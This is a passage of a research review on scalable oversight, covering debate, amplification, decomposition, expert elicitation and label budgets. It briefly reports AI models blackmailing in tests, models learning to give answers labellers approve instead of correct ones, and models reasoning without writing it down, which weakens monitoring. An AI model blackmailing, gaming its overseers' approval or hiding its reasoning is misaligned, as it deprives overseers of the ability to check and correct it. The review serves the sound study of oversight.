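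Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about treacherous AIs, where its safety training has gaps. In one test, Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scene had another name. In another experiment, training on stories of well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

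Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found their best data by trying many variants on older models, and most were much worse. It is therefore risky to assume that a new set of good examples will transfer as well as the best one did.

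### Checking without an answer key

Each of these experiments relied on correct answers to the hard tasks, which a developer would not have if they needed easy-to-hard training because nobody could label those tasks. Hase and colleagues point out that they could test only on questions that people had labelled reliably, and that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific problems. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true".

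An unreliable key can be worse than none. Suppose people label hard yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. One model is right 95% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with theirs. It agrees with their labels on

$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 77\%$$

of the questions. A second model has learned to predict exactly what the labellers will say. It agrees with them on 100%, but it's right only 80% of the time. A developer who compares the two models using these labels will pick the second. Burns and colleagues saw a milder form of this. When they used the weak supervisor's labels to decide when to stop training, the student recovered about 10 percentage points less of the gap on language tasks than when they used correct labels.

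Checking whether easy labels are enough also requires good labels on hard questions. In most of their experiments, Hase and colleagues trained on no more than 160 questions and kept the remaining hard ones, several hundred of them, for testing. So within a single subject, confirming that easy labels were enough took more hard labels than training on hard questions would have. The method saves expert time only if one check can cover many later uses. Two hundred carefully labelled questions would be enough for a rough check, since an accuracy of around 90% could be measured to within plus or minus about 4 points.

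A developer has to extrapolate to tasks that are too hard for people to judge. One approach is to train on the easiest tasks, test on progressively harder ones up to the limit of human judgement, and measure how quickly performance falls. A slow, steady decline, like the one from 74% to 57% as the examples moved from 8th grade to 3rd, would be some reason to expect performance to keep falling at a similar rate beyond that limit.

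But the trend may break exactly at the limit of human judgement. When people can mark a task correctly, they approve the right answer. A model that has learned to give right answers and a model that has learned to give answers people approve will therefore get the same marks on all of these tasks, and their answers will differ only on tasks nobody can mark. A model's written reasoning might show which it has learned, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect models' internal activity directly. The probes that Canavan and colleagues tested are a simple way to do this, but most of them picked up political leaning when used to detect truth.

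## Can hard tasks be split into parts that people can judge?

People who can't judge a piece of work as a whole may still be able to judge it one part at a time. Researchers call splitting up the work in this way task decomposition. It is a central idea in scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided.

Suppose an AI system writes a 300-page report recommending that a hospital switch to a new blood thinner. No single reviewer has time to check it all, or knows enough about clinical trials, kidneys and drug interactions. But the recommendation depends on smaller claims, such as that the new drug caused no more bleeding than the old one, and that the trial patients resembled the hospital's own. These depend on still smaller claims. The one about bleeding depends on a table on page 140, which uses a number from a published trial. Anyone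 who can read can check that the number in the table matches the one in the trial.

### Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, one of several methods proposed that year for building this idea into training. A person splits the question about the blood thinner into, for example, four smaller questions, gives these to four copies of the current model and combines their answers. The person and the copies together should do better than one copy alone, so the developer trains the model to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person splits a question among copies of this improved model. After five rounds, a single answer can replace the work of answering a tree of 4⁵ = 1,024 small questions, although nobody had to think about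 more than one split at a time. In the paper's experiments, a simple program took the person's place, and the tasks were puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network. The experiments showed that the training can work, but they didn't test whether people can split real questions well.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike and colleagues, proposes recursive reward modelling, which splits up the work of judging an answer rather than the work of producing it. The developer first trains helper models on jobs that people can judge, such as checking a citation or recalculating a dose. A reviewer then uses the helpers' findings to rate whole reports written by another system. Those ratings train a reward model, which is used to train the system that writes the reports. That system can then help people judge harder tasks.

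*AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposes having two models argue in front of a human judge. One model says that the table on page 140 of the hospital report understates the bleeding. The other replies that the figure comes from the trial. The first answers that the trial's figure covers only fatal bleeds, and the judge checks the trial report. If a report contains 1,024 basic claims and each exchange halves the part in dispute, ten exchanges leave a single claim for the judge to settle. In a small test, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59% of digits from random pixels and 89% when two debaters chose the pixels. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

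Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried decomposition with people on a realistic task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary was left. People judged one small summary at a time, so they could train the model without reading the books. Other people who had read the books rated about 5% of the final summaries as highly as a typical human-written one. Many of the rest read more like lists of events than accounts of a story, and a summary can miss the point of a book even when each of its parts is adequate.

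### Twenty judgements in a row

Small errors add up when a task has many parts. If people judge each of twenty steps correctly 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, they judge all twenty correctly with probability

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

With 200 steps, the figure is under 2%. To get all twenty right 95% of the time, they would need to be right about 99.7% of the time on each.

How much harm this does depends on how the parts fit together. If reviewers reject a report whenever any step looks wrong, false alarms will make them reject a third of sound reports. But they will notice a single wrong step 98% of the time, so few bad reports will get through. This assumes that they are as good at spotting wrong steps as at approving right ones, which is doubtful once a model has trained on their approval. In amplification, the parts are answers rather than checks. If the final answer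 needs all twenty to be right, it has a 67% chance of being right.

If three such judges voted independently on each step, the majority would get all twenty right 98% of the time. But if every judge makes the same mistake on 1% of the steps, no panel can get all twenty right more than 82% of the time. The parts can also share a false assumption, as the ten safety studies did, and checking each part separately won't reveal it.

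### Parts that still need an expert

An obvious objection is that some parts are no easier to judge than the whole. Whether the trial patients resembled the hospital's breaks down into questions about age, kidney function and other medicines, but someone still has to decide which differences matter. Whoever splits the task also has to know what belongs on the list. If nobody lists drug interactions, every listed part can pass and the report can still be dangerous. (A rubric splits a judgement in much the same way and can have the same gap.)

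Supporters can reply that hiring a specialist for ten minutes to answer one question costs much less than hiring one for weeks to work on the report, and that a rival debater has a reason to point out whatever the list left out. This reply addresses the scarcity of specialists well, but it does less about inaccuracy and does not help settle disputes about what the hospital should value.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues show that an AI can split a task badly. They had GPT-5-mini divide questions into about nine subtasks each, answer the subtasks, and pass the ones it was unsure of to members of the public. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required looking up facts, but lowered it by 42 on graduate-level science questions. On tests of whether someone in a transcript was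 being deceptive, accuracy was zero. The model had split these transcripts by their surface content, so a conversation about gardening became a set of subtasks about gardening, and none of them involved checking whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. These results cover only the 122 questions on which the model was least confident, so the numbers for each type are small. But the mistake matters, because doing the subtasks more carefully could not have corrected it.

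### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate has a more technical problem, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2020, Beth Barnes described debates in which a dishonest debater split an argument so that both sides knew it contained a mistake but neither could find it.

Her example is a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater, Alice, says that the number is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Nine of her claims are true. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one is false but not which, so he has a one in ten chance of challenging the right range. Alice then splits the range he challenges into ten more. After five rounds, the chance that Bob has picked the false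 claim every time is 1 in 100,000, and the judge sees Alice defend one true claim after another.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits the argument into parts. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and bets that his estimate is too high or too low.

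With ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates already imply that Alice's overall claim is false. If she bets that 90% is too low for some range, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. For a range picked at random, her average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

She can profit only if she knows more about where the factor is than Bob's estimates reflect. The full protocol repeats this over several levels. At each level, the rules compare Bob's estimate for a claim with his estimates for its parts, and at the lowest level a human judgement settles the bet.

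### What the guarantee requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover that answers honestly earns at least a certain average reward, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that, for any prover, some estimator using not too much more computing power can limit the prover's average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. So if training finds the best strategies for both sides, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly.

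The first half holds only if the prover can answer every subquestion and the argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing, where $\rho$ is a constant. The minimum reward for honesty is

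$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

where $d$ is the number of levels. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has a $\rho$ of 4. If a conclusion needs all twenty of its steps to be true, $\rho$ is 20. With two levels, the honest prover's reward is then at least 1/64 in the first case and only 1/8,000 in the second, so a developer would need many more debates before training had much to learn from. The protocol therefore suits evidence that accumulates, and suits a long chain of necessary steps badly. If the only arguments an honest prover can find are unstable, it may lose while telling the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because stability isn't needed for the other half of the guarantee, which protects against a dishonest prover.

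The theorem also assumes that the human judgements at the bottom are correct, so it offers no protection against systematic error in them. It concerns average rewards during training and doesn't guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate. It proves that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, since the construction in the proof needs the correct answers. The first version of the main theorem had a mistake in its definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

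Other theorists want to remove the second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider conclusions that would still hold if a small share of the human answers behind them, say 5%, were wrong. An AI that reports a false conclusion must then have misreported more than 5% of those answers, and a reviewer who checks 60 at random will catch at least one false answer about 95% of the time, however long the report is. The full proof must also ensure that the AI can't change its answers after seeing which ones the reviewer picks. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prevent such changes more efficiently by restoring the AI to a saved state before each question, which works as long as it can't store information elsewhere. In their first test, about 76 checks were enough for a calculation that used up to 67 million judgements,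 though an image classifier made the judgements instead of a person.

This approach has much the same weakness as prover-estimator debate. If a single wrong dose would make the hospital's report dangerous, the verdict "safe" is unreliable when 5% of the answers may be wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest asking several people each question, which would help with careless errors but not with mistakes that people share.

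### Specialists who only rule things out

Some tasks can't be split into parts, but the knowledge needed to judge them is spread over several people. A cardiologist who can't say what is wrong with a patient may be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such answers as labels.

Suppose each patient has one of four kinds of disease, affecting the heart, lungs, nerves or gut. For each case, the hospital picks one of four specialists at random and asks whether the disease belongs to that specialist's field. A yes gives an ordinary label. A no gives a complementary label, which names one wrong answer. Now take 100 cases with complementary labels and compare them with an AI system's diagnoses. If the AI picks something other than the ruled-out answer in 90 of them, is it right 90% of the time? No, because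 a wrong diagnosis often avoids the ruled-out answer too. With four options, a wrong diagnosis matches it only a third of the time, so 10 matches suggest about 30 wrong diagnoses. In general, with $K$ options and a share $q$ of cases in which the AI avoids the ruled-out answer, the estimated accuracy is

$$\hat{A} = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

which here gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

A developer can also use this number to improve the system. If a second version avoids the ruled-out answer in 94 cases, its estimated accuracy is 82%, and the developer keeps it and tries further changes. Yin and colleagues had software run this kind of search over ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

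But each complementary label carries little information. The estimate of 70% has a standard error of 9 points, compared with less than 5 for 100 full diagnoses, so the second version's lead could easily be luck. Matching the precision of 100 full diagnoses would take about 386 complementary labels. With 16 options and a system that is right only 20% of the time, replacing each ordinary label would take 71 complementary ones. Systems are likely to be less accurate on hard tasks, so the method needs the most labels there.

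No specialists took part in the study. Yin and colleagues generated the complementary labels from known answers, so every label was correct. If real specialists wrongly rejected one in ten of the cases in their field, the estimate in the example would drop from 70% to about 64%. Some diseases also belong to two fields, and all four specialists might reject others. Since the hospital asks only one specialist about each case, nobody would notice these conflicts.

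### What people do with the help

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested something close to decomposition in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got six narrower questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

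Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. If they had agreed with GPT-4 every time, they would have scored 75%. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Many treated finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it. Where GPT-4 had made a mistake, experts thought that only 39% of the narrower questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

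Recchia and colleagues also re-examined Anthropic's 2022 experiment on scalable oversight, in which people chatting with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a wrong answer were longer, at 5.6 human turns against 4.5. The team suspects that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model, though hard questions might also just lead to longer conversations. If the team is right, the advantage will disappear as models come to know everything the people know.

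Seeing both sides of an argument may help more. In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues found that showing people arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 hold full debates about little-known technologies. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which might argue for either side, accuracy was about 50%.

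The rise from 41% to 57.6% is less impressive than it looks. Judges who tossed a coin after the debate would have reached 50%, and with only about 90 people in this group, 57.6% isn't clearly better than that. Debate did lead many people to give up a false belief, but it's less certain that it led them to the truth.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped AI judges in three of five pairings on code and logic puzzles, mostly by stopping them from accepting wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the original debate proposal, in which rebuttals are supposed to narrow a dispute to something a weak judge can check. However, these judges could already see the whole problem and answer, so there may have been little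 left to narrow down.

### Combining human and AI judges

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, a developer could send each question to whichever is more likely to get it right. Xu and colleagues tried this with more than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority of people were right 49.9% of the time. The best combination reached 69.3%, a gain of about four correct answers over the AI alone, which could easily be chance.

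People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The researchers routed questions mainly by the AI's confidence, which was a poor guide. On the deception tests, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Yet those tests included the only set on which people did slightly better than the AI (83% against 82%). People tended to notice social manipulation there, while the AI tended to notice technical threats. A better routing signal could therefore be most useful on the questions most relevant to safety.

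Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy on the questions it was least sure about from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's own accuracy. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI got right. The gain on questions it got wrong was 5 points and might be due to chance. Xu and colleagues think people rely less on the AI when they work on subtasks without seeing its answers, but they also write that participants saw those answers, so this remains unclear. Carro and colleagues had each person discuss a debate with two AI models that argued for opposite sides. The discussion raised accuracy from 54% to 57%, which was also not a significant gain.

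### When the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict how oversight changes as the supervised system pulls ahead. They treat it as a game between an overseer and an opponent, and rate both with Elo scores, as in chess. If $E_G$ is the overseer's score and $E_H$ the opponent's, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

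Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer who is 400 points behind in a particular game wins 9% of the time. The researchers assume that skill in a game stays flat until a model has enough general ability to play, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once further ability no longer helps. If both players gain only half a point of skill in the game for each point of general ability, an overseer who is 400 points behind in general ability is 200 points behind in the game and wins 24% of the time.

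They fitted these lines to the results of language models playing four games. Debate looked the most promising, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were barely more persuasive. In a game about finding hidden flaws in code, general ability helped the opponent more than the overseer.

Developers could also oversee models in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps in ability make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only 51% of the time. With the best number of stages and a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games. A judge who guesses in debate is right 50% of the time, so 51.7% is close to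 no oversight, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

These estimates come from extending the fitted lines, and the opponents were models instructed to play that role. The overseers were also AI models, so the curves don't measure how quickly human judges would fall behind.

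## How can better judgements be drawn from a few experts?

A developer who needs specialists even after splitting up the work, but can hire only a few, can still choose how to word the question, whether the specialists talk to each other, how to combine their answers, and which items to send them.

### Scoring a draft or comparing two

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of asking lawyers about AI-written legal work. They took 30 tasks from a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favour or preparing questions for possible jurors. For each task, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write drafts that were "intermediate", "good" or "excellent" on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. These intended levels gave the researchers an answer key that didn't depend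 on either way of asking.

The 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, alternated between the two methods. On one task, a lawyer scored three drafts, one from each level, against a rubric written by legal experts. On the next, the lawyer saw three drafts two at a time and picked the better of each pair.

| | Rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
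| Pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 if the judgements put the three levels in the intended order and −1 if they reverse it. Yang and colleagues calculated it after pooling all the lawyers' judgements on a task, which is why 0.908 looks better than 66.9%. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If 17 independent judges each prefer the better draft 66.9% of the time, the majority will prefer it about 93% of the time. If each judge prefers it only 54.2% of the time, the majority will prefer it about 64% of the time. A developer who can afford only one lawyer per pair should expect the 66.9% rate.

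The rubrics did badly partly because drafts from different levels got the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time. A criterion like "mentions the filing deadline" gives equal credit to a draft that only mentions the deadline and one that also explains what happens if the client misses it. Other rubrics might do better.

### Did the lawyers just prefer longer drafts?

The excellent drafts were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. Someone who always picked the longer draft would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs.

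To see how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues had the AI rewrite the weaker drafts to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons with the new versions. They had preferred the excellent draft 70.3% of the time, and now preferred it 43.7% of the time. Let $L$ be the advantage an excellent draft gets from being longer, and $Q$ its advantage from everything else, both in percentage points. If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of $L$, then

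$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

which gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$. With drafts of equal length, lawyers would therefore prefer the excellent one about 57% of the time. That is not much better than the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures cover different sets of pairs and length may have influenced the rubric scores too. The estimate of $Q$ is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2.

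Favoring longer memos isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out. But the lawyers may have saved some time by using length as a shortcut. Developers who collect comparisons should probably keep the two drafts similar in length.

The quality levels are also artificial because all six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real memo can be thorough but unclear. When GPT-5.4 judged drafts with mixed qualities, it still did better with comparisons (58%) than with rubrics (45%), but no lawyers judged these drafts. The intended order may also differ slightly from what experienced lawyers value. In pairwise comparisons, lawyers with up to seven years' experience agreed with the intended order about 74% of the time, while those with 20 years or more agreed only 56% of the time. The senior group had only seven people, so this difference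 may be due to chance.

Rubrics still have one clear advantage in that people can audit them. If a client complains that an AI system overlooked a deadline, the developer can check whether the rubric had a criterion about deadlines and how the system's drafts scored on it. Pairwise labels don't allow this check. Yang and colleagues suggest that experts could use a rubric as a guide while comparing drafts, but they haven't tested this.

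### Asking for a number

When a developer needs an estimate, such as how many of 1,000 patients would come to harm by following an AI system's advice, it can use the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert to sway the others.

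The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a more recent version with more discussion. Each expert first looks into the question alone, then gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts then see each other's answers, compare evidence and sort out any differences in how they understood the question. Each makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* explains that the organisers don't seek consensus, because peer pressure could distort people's judgements.

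*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 76 people, who estimated 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be accurate. The average estimate from a small, randomly chosen group was usually more accurate than the typical individual's. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall, though mostly by small amounts.

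The study had no group that revised its estimates without a discussion, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. Discussion may also help more with reef measurements than with research proposals, because someone who remembers last year's starfish count can settle much of a disagreement about this year's. In *TASTE*, discussion alone did not raise agreement on research proposals. The IDEA protocol appeals to researchers in fields with little data, and *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces it to those who run trials on rare diseases.

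### Weighting experts by their scores

If experience doesn't reveal who the best judges are, a test might. In Cooke's method, also known as the Classical Model, experts first answer calibration questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert might give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer.

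The method scores each expert on statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy is roughly the probability that someone whose ranges really had a 90% chance of containing each answer would miss at least as many answers as this expert did. Information measures how narrow the ranges are. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off.

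Suppose three doctors answer ten calibration questions and then estimate the probability that an AI system's advice would harm more than 5 in 1,000 patients. The information scores and the cut-off of 0.05 are made up.

| Doctor | Answers outside the range | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 | 82% | 10% |
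| B | 3 of 10 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 | 18% | 30% |
| C | 7 of 10 | 0.000009 | 3 | 0.00003 | 0% | 80% |

A plain average of the estimates is 40%, whereas the weighted average is about 14%. Doctor C gave the narrowest ranges but was wildly overconfident, so C's estimate drops out. (The full method also checks where within the ranges the answers fall, and it picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.)

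The weights in this example are also sensitive to a single answer. If B had missed two answers instead of three, B's weight would have been 45% and the combined estimate 19%. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that weights varied a lot when they came from only a few questions.

They also compared the method with equal weights in 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. In each study, they set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested the combined forecasts on the rest. Cooke's method did better in 26 of the 33. Its forecasts were somewhat less statistically accurate than equally weighted ones but about twice as informative, so users got much narrower ranges, with a slightly higher risk that the true value fell outside them. Colson and Cooke add in *Expert elicitation using the classical model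 to validate experts* that less than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate. This seems a strong reason to test experts before relying on them, even if an organiser finds the full method too demanding.

But calibration questions have to resemble the real ones. Medicine and software security have plenty of suitable questions, because a biopsy or a test of the code can supply the answer. In law, an organiser could ask about court decisions, but predicting them is a different skill from giving good advice. For AI safety, researchers can hide a flaw in a model and score people on finding it, though skill at finding planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident. Nobody has a set of past models known to have been safe or dangerous at the level of ability that worries people most. And if experts disagree about what an AI system ought to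 do, there is no answer to score them against. Without suitable questions, the organiser has to weight the experts equally or use untested weights.

### What adjudication can repair

Another option is adjudication, in which experts settle a disagreement by discussion or hand it to a further judge. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied this by having three retinal specialists grade 1,813 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The specialists first worked alone, then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until they agreed.

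The final consensus was that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Individually, the specialists had caught 74% to 82% of these cases. A majority vote would have caught 88%, missing 25 cases.

These figures measure the specialists against their own later consensus, so they would be too low if discussion had led the group to see disease that wasn't there. But many of the errors that adjudication corrected seem to have been real. A retinal specialist reviewed 193 photographs on which the consensus differed from the majority grade of three general ophthalmologists. In 36%, the ophthalmologists' majority had missed or miscounted microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. In 20%, the difference was over whether a mark was disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. The specialists also found the boundaries between grades vague, and resolved many of their disagreements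 by agreeing on more precise definitions.

Adjudication takes a lot of time, so Krause and colleagues used it on only 0.22% of the photographs with which they developed their AI system. They trained the system on labels that had not been adjudicated and used the adjudicated ones to choose its settings. Adjudicated labels were also useful for testing. When the researchers gave the system sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 (where 1 is perfect) when measured against adjudicated grades, but barely changed when measured against majority votes. They could easily have missed the improvement if they had tested only against majority votes.

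Graders disagreed more often about eyes with disease serious enough for referral. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* found the same pattern. Three specialists in Poland disagreed about the severity of disease in 34 of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild. This isn't clear evidence that danger itself causes disagreement, because healthy eyes are easy to agree about, while a diseased eye requires a choice between several grades.

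Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested whether a different panel would reach the same consensus. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, they had two separate panels of three radiologists examine 1,100 chest X-rays and measured agreement between the panels with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Finding | Majority votes | After discussion | Present if any reader sees it |
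|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Nodule | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Radiologists who had overlooked a fracture usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. A developer could get the same benefit without discussion by counting a fracture as present if any reader saw one. Nodules are harder because readers may all see the same faint shadow but disagree about whether it is real or matters, and discussion did not bring the two panels closer together. On one X-ray, the members of each panel first disagreed about whether a lung had collapsed, then one panel agreed that it had and the other that it had not. A developer who had hired only one of those panels would have had no reason to doubt its consensus.

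Adjudication can fix oversights and confusion over definitions, but it can't supply information missing from an image. It also can't fix mistakes the whole panel shares, because the experts discuss only the images they disagree on.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

One adjudicated label could cost as much as many quick ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) looked for the best mix of good and weak labels, assuming that a good label costs $1 and a weak one 10 cents. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters first on weak labels from a small language model, then on good labels. The accuracies below are averages over three language tasks.

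| Budget | Best mix, roughly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 650 weak labels | 70% |
| $257 | 1,220 weak and 135 good | 77% |
| $1,025 | 420 weak and 980 good | 82% |
| $4,097 | 4,100 good | 87% |

A developer with very little money can't buy enough good labels to teach the model the task, so weak ones are the better purchase. A developer with a few hundred dollars can use weak labels to teach the model roughly what to do, and after that each extra dollar improves the model more if it is spent on good labels. A developer with thousands of dollars can buy only good labels.

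Larger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on a set of exam questions after only ten examples, although its earlier training may have made those questions unusually easy for it. The post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* had raised this possibility. It argues that people could understand most actions of early powerful AI systems if they spent long enough on each, so the constraint is the cost per judgement. If stronger models learn from fewer labels, developers may do best to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each. A developer who had $10,000 and needed only ten labels could spend $1,000 on each, enough for hours of a specialist's time instead of the few minutes that most labels get.

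Cheap labels now often come from AI systems. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, priced a human comparison of two answers at $1.30 and an AI-generated one at one or two cents. When they trained three models to be helpful, a few hundred dollars of AI-generated data brought most of the improvement. Human data caught up for only two of the models, at about $13,000, and never caught up on summaries.

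Mixing the two sources didn't help either, which seems to contradict Mallen and Belrose. But Mallen and Belrose found mixtures useful with budgets of a few hundred dollars, when the model was trained on the weak labels first. Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures only with a budget of $13,000, and combined both sources in each stage of training. The human labels in Banerjee and colleagues' study also didn't come from specialists, and an AI judge decided which answers were better. The results are therefore a good reason not to pay crowdworkers for routine comparisons, but they don't show that AI labels can replace experts on tasks that AI systems judge badly, such as ranking the safety proposals in *TASTE*.

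A developer who uses an AI judge still needs experts to check it, but can save money by choosing which items they check. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random samples of items and measures how well the judge agrees with other AI models on each sample. It then sends experts the sample on which this agreement is closest to the agreement across all the items. This reduced the number of expert labels needed by 32.5% compared with sending a random sample. The method works only if a sample that is typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with experts, which may not be true if all the models make the same mistakes.

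Evaluators also have to choose between labelling more items and having more people label each one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings of AI systems than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items. The results may differ because the more people disagree about an item, the more ratings it needs.

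### When experts hold different standards

Some disagreements persist despite discussion, better questions and more money, because the experts want different things, as the three psychiatrists did. A developer then has three main options.

The simplest method is to average the experts' labels or take a majority vote. This gives every expert a say, spares the developer from picking a side, and reduces the effect of careless errors. But the result depends on who is on the panel, and it may reflect a standard that nobody holds. Suppose three doctors agree that an answer is acceptable only if it is both safe and honest about its limits. One judges an answer to be both, another judges it safe but not honest, and the third judges it honest but not safe. Majority votes would then label the answer safe, honest and unacceptable, which contradicts the rule all three doctors share.

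| | Safe? | Honest about its limits? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor 3 | No | Yes | No |
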